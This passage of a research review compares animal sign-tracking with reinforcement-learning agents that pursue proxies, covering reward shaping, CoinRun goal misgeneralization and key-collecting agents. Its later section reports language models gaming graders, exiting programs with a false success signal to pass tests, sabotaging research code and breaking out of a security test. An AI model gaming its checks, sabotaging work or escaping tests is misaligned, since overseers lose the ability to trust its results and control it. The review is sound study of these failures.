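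Only three of the 20 rats would have counted as goal-trackers, so the study couldn't establish whether goal-tracking goes with model-based choice. Moin Afshar and colleagues also fitted the combined model to data from each rat's lever training. Object values alone best explained most rats' behavior, while the model-based system alone did better for the strongest goal-trackers. With only 125 trials per rat, they couldn't estimate all five parameters reliably, so they fixed four at typical values and estimated only the weight. The weight closely matched the rats' sign-tracking scores, but both came from the same lever training, so this agreement is not an independent test.

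Every rat also did the lever training before the choice task, and both tasks used levers. The researchers checked whether this overlap had an effect and found that rats were no more model-free with the lever in the familiar position than with the other lever. Testing half the rats in the opposite order, or replacing the levers in the choice task, could rule out a more general effect.

### Adding the state of the body

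In all of these models, the lever's object value changes only with experience, so they can't explain why salt depletion made a lever attractive at once, or why a dopamine blocker made one less attractive on the first trial. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) addressed this by letting the animal's current state alter what it has learned as soon as it meets the cue again.

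Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, set out the two forms of this adjustment. For pleasant outcomes, the adjusted reward r̃ is the learned reward r multiplied by a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the state of the body:

r̃ = κr

When κ is 1, the reward keeps its learned value. Hunger might raise κ to 2 and double the pull of a food cue, while a large meal might lower it to 0.3. If a lever had a learned value of 0.9, a κ of 0.3 would cut its pull to 0.27 before the rat had any new experience. A drug that lowered κ could likewise weaken sign-tracking from the first trial.

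Multiplication fails for the salt lever, because it would only strengthen the rats' aversion. Zhang and colleagues therefore used addition for unpleasant outcomes:

r̃ = r + log κ

When κ is 1, its natural logarithm is 0 and the learned value does not change. When κ is 3, the logarithm is about 1.10, so a learned value of −0.6 becomes −0.6 + 1.10 = 0.50 and the lever becomes attractive.

This reproduces the salt result, but only by using a different formula for unpleasant outcomes. Using addition for all outcomes would make a cue that signalled nothing (r = 0) attractive whenever κ rose above 1, whereas multiplication keeps its value at 0.

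Smith and Read propose that multiplication is enough if an outcome has several attributes, each with its own bodily need. Drinking salty water supplies salt, but very salty water can also leave too much salt in the blood. In their example, a moderate solution scores 0.5 for supplying salt and 0 for the risk of excess, while a strong one scores 1 and −1. They multiply the first score by the need for salt and the second by the need to avoid excess, then add the results. They set the need to avoid excess at 2. The table gives the totals for three of their values for the need for salt, and for a value of 5, calculated with the same formula.

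| Need for salt | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

As the need rises from 1 to 3, the strong solution changes from unpleasant to attractive under the same formula. The simulated rat still prefers the moderate solution, as real rats did. Once the need passes 4, the preference reverses, which the experiments did not find. Smith and Read acknowledge this and argue that a living animal probably couldn't reach such an extreme need. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to rats, so nobody can yet tell where the limit would fall.

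Giving each need its own factor has a clearer advantage, because it can explain why a need changes the response to one cue and not another. In the 2013 salt experiment, a second lever signalled sugar, and this lever was no more or less attractive when the animals needed salt. An earlier experiment found similar selectivity in neurons of the ventral pallidum. During training, these neurons responded strongly only to the sugar cue. After salt depletion, they responded to the salt cue at least as strongly as to the sugar cue, starting the first time it was presented. A single factor for all rewards, such as the overall level of dopamine, would have amplified the response to the sugar cue too.

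Smith and Read assume that the cue brings back a memory of the taste, which the rat then re-evaluates in its current state. This doesn't explain how the rat knows that the taste meets its need. An inborn link between the taste of salt and a shortage of salt would explain it. If so, a new need could make a cue attractive this quickly only when the animal has such a link or has already learned that the reward meets the need.

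## Reward cues in people

According to *When cues take the wheel*, people so rarely approach reward cues openly that researchers usually have to infer attraction from eye movements or from how much a cue distracts someone. This makes it hard to tell whether people sign-track, since someone may also look at a cue because they want to know what is coming or simply because it has just appeared.

Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2025), in *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, found 48 relevant studies from 1974 onwards. Some used the term "sign-tracking" loosely and others never used it. Only eight let people touch the cue. Ten showed the cue and the reward on a screen, 22 measured how much a reward cue distracts people from a task, and eight used other methods, such as games. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality.

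### Levers for adults and children

Four of the eight studies with touchable cues date from the 1970s and 1980s. Two of them tested children with a "clown box" that gave out rewards through its mouth. Three of the four found no clear behaviour directed at the cue. The fourth found that people responded to the cue when it came with money, but not when the two came separately.

Adults may hold back from a reward cue because they have learned not to touch what isn't theirs. People also expect moving a lever to do something, and someone who presses it because they mistakenly think this earns the reward may not be attracted to the lever itself. In *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) tried a picture of a lever that 138 people could move with their gaze, but worried that participants would think the reward depended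 on moving it. The results were inconclusive.

Children touch levers more readily. In a 2023 experiment, 40 children aged 9 to 12 watched a lever come out 40 times, each time followed by a token worth 20 cents. The researchers scored them with an index like the one used for rats. Nineteen children scored at least 0.5, the usual cut-off for sign-trackers. None scored below −0.5, so the researchers compared the sign-trackers with the other 21 children, who on average had almost no preference (0.06).

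Parents of the sign-trackers reported more externalizing behaviour, which includes inattention, impulsiveness and defiance. However, the groups did not differ in the children's own reports of impulsiveness or in tests of it. The sign-trackers' families also had lower incomes and more trouble affording basic needs, which could contribute to such behaviour. Of the four recent studies with touchable cues, including this one, two linked sign-tracking to impulsivity and two did not.

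### Separating people by gaze

A 2020 experiment combined eye-tracking with brain scans in 129 healthy men. In each of 80 trials, the men saw one of five patterns, each with its own tone, on one side of a screen for three seconds. A picture of coins then appeared on the other side, showing a result between a €2 loss and a €2 win. Each pattern always led to the same result.

During the last second of the pattern's display, the researchers measured how much longer each man looked at the pattern than at the place where the coins would appear. They then calculated how this difference changed with the pattern's value. The third of the men whose gaze shifted most towards the pattern as its value rose were the sign-trackers, and the third with the opposite tendency were the goal-trackers, with 43 men in each group. Both groups looked mostly at the pattern, so a "goal-tracker" here is someone who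 looked relatively more at the location of the coins when he expected to win.

In sign-trackers, activity in the nucleus accumbens followed the reward prediction error. The researchers could not detect this signal in goal-trackers, and the difference between the groups was statistically reliable. In part of the parietal cortex, goal-trackers responded more strongly to a state prediction error, which measures how unexpected an event is regardless of its value. If someone thinks a picture has a 70% chance of appearing and it does, the state prediction error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, whether the picture shows a win or a loss. Sign-trackers showed this signal too, so both groups seem to have learned which events followed which.

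These results resemble the dopamine recordings from rats, but a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen and can't identify dopamine. The difference in the accumbens was also less certain when the researchers analysed wins alone (p = 0.065).

When the patterns appeared behind an unrelated button-pressing task, those that had signalled wins made the men press more and those that had signalled losses made them press less. This effect was stronger in sign-trackers. But when asked to pick the better of two patterns, goal-trackers were right 97.8% of the time and sign-trackers 95.2%, which was not a reliable difference. This is better evidence of equal learning than the rat studies offer, because it tests knowledge of the cues directly.

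The experiment also shows why gaze is an ambiguous measure. The goal-trackers' gaze best fit a model in which people look at a pattern while they are unsure what will follow. The sign-trackers' gaze seemed to reflect both uncertainty and the pattern's value, so even their long looks at a cue may partly be attempts to learn.

### When cues mislead choices

Degni, Mattioni and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Pavlovian value updating alters decision-making in sign-trackers*, tested whether reward cues make people choose badly. Sixty volunteers who had not eaten for three hours learned that two patterns each usually signalled a different snack they liked, while a third signalled nothing. They then chose between two levers on a picture of a slot machine. The "rich" lever gave one of the snacks with a probability of 70%, and the "poor" lever gave the other with a probability of 30%. A reward that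 someone missed by choosing the other lever stayed available, so the best strategy was to choose the rich lever on about 70% of trials.

In the final phase, the patterns reappeared while people chose, but did not affect the rewards. Sign-trackers did worse than goal-trackers when the patterns were present, because they favoured the lever that delivered the snack the pattern had signalled.

They might have given the patterns too much weight, or they might have been slow to learn that the patterns no longer mattered. Degni and colleagues combined the two influences on each lever as follows:

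W = (1 − ω)V(lever) + ωV(cue)

V(lever) is what the person has learned about the lever, V(cue) is how strongly the pattern signals that lever's snack, and ω is the weight of the pattern. Suppose ω is 0.3, and V(lever) is 0.7 for the rich lever and 0.3 for the poor one. If V(cue) for the poor lever is still 0.8, that lever scores 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, almost as much as the rich lever's 0.49. Once V(cue) has fallen to 0.3, the poor lever scores only 0.30. A person can therefore choose badly because ω is high or because V(cue) falls too slowly.

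The data from this modelling study supported slow updating. The suggestion that sign-trackers persist after the food stops because they learn slowly is based on this finding, but the study tested people, so applying the result to rats is an extrapolation.

The groups also differed less than their names suggest. Degni and colleagues split the sample at the median of a gaze index that runs from −1 (looking only at the place where the snack would appear) to +1 (looking only at the pattern). Sign-trackers averaged 0.88 and goal-trackers 0.35, so even the typical goal-tracker looked more at the pattern than at the snack's location.

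### Approach or action?

An experiment with 46 people suggests that the prospect of reward biases people towards action more narrowly than psychologists often say. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, asked them to sort pictures of mushrooms for money. In one block, acting meant moving the cursor onto a mushroom to collect it. In the other, acting meant avoiding collecting it, either by moving the cursor away and clicking elsewhere or by releasing a button. In both blocks, acting was the better choice for half of the mushrooms and doing nothing for the rest.

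People then learned that certain patterns signalled gains or losses of up to €1. When these patterns later filled the background of the mushroom task, those signalling gains made people more likely to collect mushrooms and less likely to act to avoid them. Patterns signalling losses had the opposite effect. Predicted reward therefore did not simply encourage action, or the patterns for gains would have increased both collecting and active avoidance.

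Predicted reward therefore seems to favour approach and to hinder active withdrawal. This fits the finding that the chicks couldn't learn to walk away from a food cup in order to reach it. But people in the mushroom task moved towards or away from the mushroom, not the pattern in the background. The experiment shows that a cue can change other behaviour, but not that people approach the cue itself.

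### Distractors that cost money

In studies of attentional capture, people have a reason not to look at a reward cue. They typically search a screen for a target, such as the only diamond among several circles, while one of the circles has a distinctive colour. In Brian Anderson's experiments, people first earned money for finding targets of a particular colour. When that colour later appeared on a shape they were supposed to ignore, they took longer to find the target. But their slowness could reflect a trained habit of looking for the colour, since they had once been paid to find it.

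Mike Le Pelley and colleagues dealt with this problem by using colours that never appeared on the target and only signalled how much a correct response would earn. People were still slower when the colour signalled a large reward. In versions with eye-tracking, looking at the coloured shape cancelled the reward, yet people looked at it more often when the reward was large, so they lost large rewards more often than small ones.

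This is the closest human parallel to omission training, since people never had to look at the coloured shape to get the reward and could only lose it by looking. That also makes it hard to explain the attraction as a mistaken belief that looking earns the reward. But an eye movement takes a fraction of a second and is hard to hold back, whereas a pigeon has to move its whole head to peck a key and may cross a long box to reach it. The task also has no equivalent of waiting at the food cup. Some researchers treat people who are less distracted as more like goal-trackers, but those people may just be better at concentrating.

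Uncertain rewards make the distraction stronger. In a version of the task described by Heck and colleagues, the colours differ in how predictable the reward is, and the less predictable colours attract more attention even when this harms performance. Rats similarly respond more to an unreliable lever. One explanation is that a cue with uncertain consequences needs closer monitoring. This fits people better than rats, because gnawing a lever doesn't provide information the way a glance can.

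### Drinking, sex and the stability of gaze scores

If sign-tracking makes people vulnerable to addiction, it should be more common among heavy drinkers. Heck, Simon and colleagues tested this in 106 adults with an average age of 22 (*Sign Tracking and Alcohol Consumption*). A blue rectangle stayed at one end of the screen, and a second one appeared at the other end for three seconds. On 80% of trials, a coin worth points then appeared on the first rectangle. The researchers statistically sorted people into three groups by where they looked during those three seconds.

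Sign-trackers averaged 5.4 on a 12-point questionnaire about drinking, compared with 4.1 for goal-trackers and 3.9 for intermediates. Group membership accounted for about 6% of the variation in drinking. The groups did not differ reliably on the other measures of alcohol use or personality, including impulsivity.

When Heck and colleagues repeated the task with 159 people, they found no reliable difference in drinking. Sign-tracking scores had a correlation of −0.06 with scores on the drinking questionnaire. In a separate test with pairs of pictures, sign-trackers looked first at the alcohol picture slightly more often than intermediates did, but not reliably more often than goal-trackers. This was the only measure related to sign-tracking. Heavier drinkers weren't more likely to look at the alcohol pictures first, although they looked at them for longer overall.

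The failure to replicate isn't decisive. Only about 22 people in the second study were sign-trackers, and participants could win just points and badges, while those in the first study also entered a draw for a voucher. But the small number of sign-trackers is itself a problem, because the two studies used almost the same task. The table compares both studies with the children and with an adult study from the review.

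| People tested | Measure | Sign-trackers | Intermediates | Goal-trackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 adults (first alcohol study) | Gaze | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| 159 adults (second alcohol study) | Gaze | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 50 adults | Lever presses and gaze | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 40 children | Touching the lever or the reward | 48% | 52% | 0% |

The proportions also differ between rat studies, but researchers have tested the same rats over several weeks. Each person in the alcohol studies did the task in a single session, so the results can't show whether someone who sign-tracks today would do so next month. In the second study, the two measures of attention to the reward's location, total looking time and number of looks, had a correlation of only 0.20. Neither study included a cue that signalled nothing, which would have shown how much people look at any rectangle that suddenly appears.

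Female rats often sign-track more than males, but the evidence for such a difference in people is weak. In the first alcohol study, 26 of 71 women (37%) and 9 of 34 men (26%) were sign-trackers, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Among the children, 8 of 16 girls and 11 of 24 boys sign-tracked.

The alcohol studies had conflicting results, but even consistent results couldn't have shown that sign-tracking leads to addiction. The studies tested healthy volunteers, excluded regular users of other drugs, and measured drinking and gaze at about the same time. Heavy drinking could change how people respond to reward cues, or a third factor such as stress could affect both. Researchers would need to test people before they start drinking and follow them for years to find out which comes first.

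## Proxies and intermediate states in trained AI agents

Computer programs trained with rewards have also pursued things their designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to get more reward. Sometimes an agent pursues a proxy or an intermediate state because it gets reward for doing so. In other cases the reward matches what the designers intended, but the agent has learned to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training.

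Such behaviour can also have different explanations. The agent may have the proxy as a goal and find new routes to it when conditions change. It may have a habit, a response that certain sights trigger whatever the result. Or training may have been consistent with two different aims, and the agent may have learned the one its designers did not intend. Few experiments fully separate these possibilities, though several make one of them less likely.

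### A bicycle that earned reward by circling

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

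Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with an agent moving along a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. With no time limit and no discounting, it can eventually earn more this way than by going straight to the goal.

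The agent in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It went around in circles, hitting the same few targets over and over, instead of finishing the race. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

Both agents were rewarded for circling, so the mistake was in the designers' instructions, not in how the agents read their reward. It is harder to say whether the bicycle agent had circling as a goal or just a habit of steering to one side. An obstacle on the circle would help to show which, since an agent with that goal should find a way round it and resume collecting the reward.

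### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called shaping, like the hand-training of pigeons. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing what the agent ought to do. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ (phi), which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is then

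F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential generally gains a bonus, and one that moves back has to repay it. Consider a loop from A to B and back, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9:

A → B: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

B → A: 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1

The second bonus comes a step later, so from the start of the loop it counts as 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. This cancels the first bonus, so the agent gains nothing however many times it goes round. The cancellation depends on the γ in the formula. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(next) − Φ(now), the bonuses are 1 and −1, and the loop gives a total of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so an agent could gain slightly by circling.

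The same cancellation happens on any path. Each state's potential enters once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign and the same discount, when it leaves. After T steps, only the two ends of the path remain:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(first state), which the agent can't change. So all policies that start from the same state receive the same total bonus in the long run, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

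Klassen proves this by showing that the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(now). In a state with a potential of 3, if turning left was worth 5 and turning right 4, they are now worth 2 and 1, so left is still better by 1. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so the bonus also preserves the ranking of policies that are good but not perfect.

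In the row of positions, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting. A step forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as before the designer added the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus without this form would change the best policy in some possible task, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The same bonus may do no harm in other tasks.

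The theorem also covers intermediate states. In one test problem, an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a final square. The potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of stages completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the final square. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10, so the agent gets a signal of progress long before it finishes. But the flags don't become worth collecting for their own sake, because the bonuses add up to the same total for every path with the same start and end.

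The guarantee applies to the best policy, which an agent that has not finished learning may not have found. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its estimates of value. The bonus therefore works like a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. If training stops early, an agent could still be drawn to a state whose potential was set too high.

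### CoinRun: a coin that was always at the end

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes failures that no choice of bonus would have prevented, because the agents were already rewarded for the right thing. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right beside a wall.

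They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning an agent stays capable in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different objective, and so earns little reward.

The coin may still have had some influence. The researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and their trained agents reached it somewhat more often.

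In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had always earned the same reward, so it is natural to interpret the agent's behaviour as a misread instruction. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, which also fits this interpretation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels.

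*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent as usual, then had it continue learning in levels where the coin was not at the end, without any information about reward there. The agent reportedly learned to go for the coin. Seeing that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places may therefore help an agent even if it isn't told which one is rewarded.

### Moving right, or moving to the wall?

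Langosco and colleagues looked inside the agent to see what it had learned to value. Their training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, where the coin had always been. If the actor had been aiming for the most valuable place, it should have stopped there, but it passed through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

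So a tendency to move right explains the actor's behaviour better than pursuit of either the coin or the place that the critic valued most. That tendency is closer to a habit than to a desire for a particular place, but it was flexible, since the agent ran, jumped and avoided enemies in levels it had never seen.

The researchers also proposed a formal way to tell a goal from a simpler reaction. They compare how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is if a "device" is reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But they had constructed these paths by hand to represent each kind of behaviour, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't be used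 to determine what the CoinRun agent was doing.

A maze experiment is a clearer case of an ambiguous instruction. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated "yellow things" from "diagonal lines", and the designers might have meant either. The agent generalised by colour, which is wrong only if the designers cared about shape.

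Agents sometimes keep using a proxy even when training contradicts it. In another maze, agents trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. Ambiguity in training therefore can't be the whole explanation. A rough guide that is easy to learn may bring enough reward for the agent to keep using it.

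### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues built mazes containing keys and chests and rewarded the agent only for opening chests. Opening a chest required a key and used it up, so the agent needed keys to get the reward, whereas moving right in CoinRun was useful only because of where the coin was. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

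In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This brought no extra reward and delayed the reward for the chest. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only displayed the keys it already had, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often either behaviour occurred, but they show that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training.

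The prediction-error formula shows how keys could acquire value without earning any reward. Suppose the agent expects a future reward of 0.6 before it picks up a key and 0.9 once it has one, because a chest is now within reach. With the γ of 0.999 that the researchers used, picking up the key produces an error of 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, which strengthens whatever led to it. This is correct in training, because the key does bring the agent closer to a reward. But the value learned in training no longer applies when there are more keys than chests.

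With γ so close to 1, training also penalizes delay only slightly. A 50-step detour reduces the value of a later chest by only about 5%, so an agent could learn to take long detours for keys and lose little discounted reward.

The agent's attempts to collect keys from the display are weak evidence that it came to want keys for themselves, since those keys could never have helped to open anything. The attempts could also be a perceptual error, in which the agent reacts to anything on the screen that looks like a key. The agent's network was fixed during the test, so it could not learn from its mistakes. Its persistence shows how it generalised from training, but doesn't show that it would have kept collecting useless keys after more experience. Further training in the test mazes would show whether the behaviour fades.

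An agent may also fetch surplus keys because it cannot tell that they are surplus. No training maze required it to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, so it may have learned only a rule such as "collect keys, then visit chests". If so, the keys are still a means to open chests, and the agent has misjudged how many it needs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the intended goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, although an agent following the proxy may collect keys a little too early. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, that agent would make long detours for keys it can't use. If training consists almost entirely of the first kind of level, reward alone gives the designer little control over which goal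 the agent learns.

### Language models that game a score

The question takes a different form for language models, because they can recognise that someone is scoring them. A model trained to write code, for example, may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It might then repeat that trick, or it might start looking for ways to raise its score in unrelated tasks.

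For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues collected about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the method used to grade its answers on small, mostly harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They then trained GPT-4.1 and several other models to imitate these answers. The trained models also gamed scores in new settings, for example by preferring less knowledgeable graders and writing reward functions that would give them the highest reward. GPT-4.1 also began to give harmful answers unrelated to scores, including fantasies about ruling as a dictator.

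The new tasks required different actions, so the models had learned more than a fixed response. However, they learned by copying examples and received no reward for a high score, so their behaviour can't be due to scores repeatedly coming before a reward, as keys came before chests. The models may have inferred what sort of assistant would give such answers and then acted like that assistant in other tasks too. That could look like wanting a high score, but the models could also have been interpreting the examples broadly.

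In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used rewards to train it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious requests and sometimes trying to sabotage research code.

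The most useful comparison changed the training instructions to allow cheating. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. If reward had simply made high scores attractive, this change should have made little difference, because cheating earned reward either way. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether cheating counted as breaking the rules or as part of the task.

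This doesn't show that the model had no interest in scores. The study mostly measured harmful behaviour, and a model can sabotage code without caring how anyone scores it. A more direct test would give a model an unfamiliar task where it can either raise its score or do what the user wants, and would then remove any benefit from the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

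### Agents designed to approach cues

Some engineers have deliberately given agents an attraction to cues. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching for a radio beacon on a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre cells. Doorways lead to places with a clear line to the beacon, so they serve as cues for a good outcome. Areas where the agents lose GPS and become unsure of their own position serve as cues for a bad one. Shan and colleagues assume that the agents have already learned these associations.

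The cues affect the agents in two ways. An agent earns 8 for entering a gate from a place without a clear line to the beacon and loses 8 for entering an area without GPS, while completing the mission earns 100. The cues also directly bias its choice of action, through a score for each action:

score = Q + βg

Q is the learned value of the action, β sets the strength of the bias, and g is positive for a step into a gate, negative for a step into an area without GPS, and zero otherwise. The size of g depends on the learned value of the agent's current state.

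The bias has to differ between actions, as in Lesaint and colleagues' model of pigeons, because an equal bonus for every action would cancel out. Suppose stepping into a gate has a Q-value of 2 and another step has a Q-value of 3. Adding 1.5 only to the step into the gate raises its score to 3.5, so the agent now tends to enter the gate.

In the simulations, the biased agents learned faster than the unbiased ones. The version that also planned ahead settled into stable behaviour after about 200 episodes. In an earlier paper from the same group, *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) also found faster learning, averaged over 60 runs of a task that rewarded agents for entering a gate. They suggest that groups of agents might one day divide into sign-trackers and goal-trackers with complementary roles, but they did not test this. Both papers report only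 simulations, and Shan and colleagues leave trials on physical robots to future work.

The reward for gates doesn't have the form that the shaping theorem requires, because an agent keeps it after leaving the gate. Under the formula, an agent could collect another 8 each time it stepped out of a gate and back in. With the γ of 0.98 used in the simulations, doing this indefinitely would be worth 8/(1 − 0.98²), or about 202, ignoring the smaller rewards and penalties. That is more than the 100 for finding the beacon. A badly formed bonus can therefore make circling the best policy, but learners don't always discover it. The trained agents didn't, and by the end of training one version completed the mission in 31 steps.

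These agents approach gates partly because their designers reward them for it and partly because the designers added a bias to their choices. Their behaviour shows that an attraction to cues can help an agent learn, provided the cues lead somewhere useful. It provides little evidence about whether an agent would develop such an attraction without being designed to have one.

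## The argument from animal reward cues to learned agents

The agent that fetched useless keys and the rat that gnaws a lever both go out of their way for something that used to come before a reward, so it is tempting to explain them in the same way. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. In animals, states that predict reward gain a pull that expected gain does not explain.
2. This pull comes from a way of learning values that artificial learners share.
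3. Some intermediate states, such as holding resources, come before reward in many tasks.
4. The pull lasts after the link to reward has gone.
5. So trained agents will tend to pursue such states for themselves.

The conclusion might be true even if the argument fails. An agent could gather resources because it plans ahead, or because training happened to produce a goal that involves them. Neither explanation requires the agent to resemble a rat, but the two predict different behaviour once the resources become useless.

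### Pull during training and after it

Whether expected gain explains attraction to a cue depends on when the gain disappears. Many pigeons in omission training keep pecking while they are still learning, but the key-collecting agent's keys became useless only after its training ended.

An ordinary artificial learner should do well in omission training. Suppose it starts by valuing pecking and holding back at 1 each, then corrects a tenth of its error after each trial. The first cancelled meal lowers the value of pecking to 0.9, while holding back is still worth 1. After ten cancelled meals, pecking is worth about 0.35. A learner that usually takes the higher-valued action will have stopped pecking long before then, apart from the occasional random try.

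The animal evidence supports the first premise for some animals under some procedures (though in one laboratory the pecking nearly stopped), but the agent experiments don't reproduce the effect. The closest case is the maze agent that kept heading for the corner, but the corner still predicted the cheese's location fairly well.

### An evolved response or a learned value

The second premise faces the most objections. One is that learning may provide only the prediction of reward, with the tendency to approach coming from evolution. Shan and colleagues, who built the gate-seeking agents, describe Pavlovian responses as automatic and dependent on mappings that evolution has specified. In their account, a hard-wired system reacts at once to hunger or thirst, and a learned part links the cue to the outcome.

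Engineers who want sign-tracking in a machine have to hard-wire the response themselves. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022), a study of signalling between artificial agents, defines Pavlovian control as a fixed, reflex-like response to a learned prediction. If the designer chose retreat instead of approach as the response, the same learning would produce an agent that backs away.

The animal evidence mostly fits this division, especially the newly hatched chicks that directed feeding movements at a signal although they had never fed themselves. Goal-trackers seem to support it too, because value learning alone should make the cue equally attractive to rats that have learned equally well. But it is uncertain whether they have.

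In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, compares two experiments that also suggest an inborn contribution. In the salt-lever experiment, the rats needed no experience of salt satisfying them. In the other, thirsty rats acted as though they did not know that sugar water would satisfy their thirst unless it had done so before.

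Byrnes's explanation is that inborn circuits respond to particular outcomes, such as salt, that the brain predicts within the next few seconds. For anything further off, he thinks rats rely on a single stored estimate of how good a thing is, which changes only with experience. The salt lever came out just before the salt, so the inborn circuits could respond to it. If he is right, some of the most striking animal evidence for cue attraction depends on circuits that an ordinary artificial learner lacks, and rats and such learners share only the slower, stored estimate.

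### What a network shares between situations

Standard learners don't sign-track in simulations of the lever test, but this doesn't settle whether the second premise is false. The model that reproduced the rats' behavior worked because it attached values to objects and applied those values across situations, and neural networks also apply what they learn in one situation to others.

A small example shows how that could lead a learner to value a key it has no use for. Suppose the learner estimates value by adding up the weights of the features it detects. One feature is "a key is in view" and another is "a key is in view and a chest is still closed". In training, every key comes with a closed chest, so both features are always present together and every correction changes both weights by the same amount. If a key is worth 0.9 in training and the weights start at zero, each ends at 0.45.

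If the agent is then put in a maze with a key but no closed chests, only the first feature is present, and the learner values the key at 0.45 even though it is worth nothing. A learner that stored a separate value for each complete situation would have no entry for this one and would start from its default. The pull towards the useless key therefore comes from sharing features across situations. If some training mazes had contained useless keys, the learner would have given a weight of 0 to the key alone and 0.9 to the combination.

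This is a good reply to the claim that artificial learners have nothing in common with sign-trackers, but it doesn't establish the whole premise. In the rat model, the lever's value outweighs the knowledge that the cup is the quicker route, trial after trial, even while learning continues, whereas the network's mistake persists only in situations where training never revealed it.

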